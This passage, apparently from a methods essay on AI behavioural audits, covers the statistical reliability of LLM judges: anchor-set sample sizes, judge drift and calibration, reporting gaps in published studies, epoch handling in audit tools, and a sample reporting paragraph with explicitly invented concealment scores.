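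The sample-size formula for comparing two models also works here. If the changes on individual transcripts have a standard deviation of $s$, an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of $\delta$ requires about $7.85(s/\delta)^2$ anchors. With a noise variance of 0.8 and three judgments of each transcript with each version, noise contributes $2 \times 0.8/3 = 0.53$ to $s^2$. If differences in how the two versions score particular transcripts contribute another 0.47, $s$ is 1 point. Detecting a shift of half a point then requires about 32 anchors, and detecting a shift of 0.2 points requires nearly 200. An audit that reports slight differences between models therefore needs many more than 20 anchors.

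The anchors should cover the whole scale, with extra transcripts near the threshold. A new version might score mild cases lower and serious cases higher, which would leave the mean the same but change the elicitation rate. The auditor should therefore compare the share of flagged anchors as well as the mean.

A sensible schedule is to score the anchors at the start and end of each audit, and with both versions whenever the judge changes. If the anchor scores shift, the safest response is to re-judge the older models' stored transcripts with the new judge, and the fallback is to correct the scores. In Sunkavalli's simulation, calibrating both Sonnet versions against 100 human-scored essays removed the false 133-point drop on average, and the remaining error was at most 13 points in 95% of cases. Calibration helped much less with individual essays, where the typical error, averaged over the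 judges, fell only from 191 points to 160.

### What studies and tools report

Published work rarely contains enough detail to repeat these checks. Anand searched for papers from 2024 to 2026, found 628 and coded a random sample, of which 227 papers used a judge to compare systems:

| Detail in the paper | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Name of the judge model | 91% |
| Number of items | 70% |
| Any measure of uncertainty | 46% |
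| Exact version of the judge | 39% |
| Whether the evaluation was run more than once | 20% |

A language model coded the papers, and a person independently coded 30 of them. Their figures for repetition were close, at 20% and 17%. They agreed less about versions, because the person accepted more descriptions as exact. The 20% may be too high, since some of those papers may have repeated their judgments only to swap the order of the answers.

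Audit tools can hide the same information. Each epoch in Petri is a new conversation, so an audit with five epochs doesn't judge any transcript more than once. A user can also replace the usual average over epochs with the median, the most common score or the maximum. The maximum tends to rise with the number of epochs, so one model could look worse than another only because it was run for five epochs instead of one. Auditors should report how they combined the epochs and whether the judge scored any transcript twice. Gupta and colleagues advise always citing Bloom results together with the configuration file that produced them.

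*Reliability without Validity* proposes a minimum protocol for anyone who deploys a judge. It requires at least three runs at temperature zero with caching turned off, comparisons in both orders, a coefficient that corrects for chance, and at least two different benchmarks. When test–retest reliability is above 0.95, it also requires a check that position bias is below 0.10.

Audits need two changes to this protocol. The repeats should use the same temperature as the audit, because repeats at temperature 0 would miss most of the noise in an audit that samples at temperature 1. The protocol also needs an anchor set, because Norman and colleagues ran all their tests within five weeks and left longer-term stability for later research.

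Zhu and Zhang also recommend that every evaluation state how precisely it can identify its judge. The weakest identification is a model name alone. A dated version is better, but it fixes only the model's weights, and the provider can still change the servers. The strongest is a model run on the auditor's own hardware, with a record of the weights, software and settings.

### A model reporting paragraph

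For the example audit of 400 transcripts, with invented results, the report could read:

> The judge (Model J, version of 12 October 2026, temperature 1) scored one transcript from each of 400 scenarios once. The mean concealment score was 2.6 (95% interval 2.4 to 2.9), and 11% of transcripts scored 7 or higher (8% to 14%). To measure the judge's noise, the auditors had it score 80 of the stored transcripts five more times over three days, with identical prompts and settings and no reuse of stored answers (all 400 repeat responses had different identifiers). Half of the 80 had first scores from 5 to 8 (the middle group), and the overall noise figures weight each half by its group's share of the audit. The standard error of measurement was 0.5 points overall and 1.1 points in the middle group. Two judgments of the same transcript fell on opposite sides of the threshold of 7 4.5% of the time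 overall and 30% of the time in the middle group. The noise figures exclude six repeat responses that contained no usable score. The judge also scored 60 anchor transcripts three times before the audit and three times after, and their mean changed by 0.04 points (−0.1 to 0.2). The auditors did not test a second judge. The prompt, settings, raw responses and anchor scores accompany this report.
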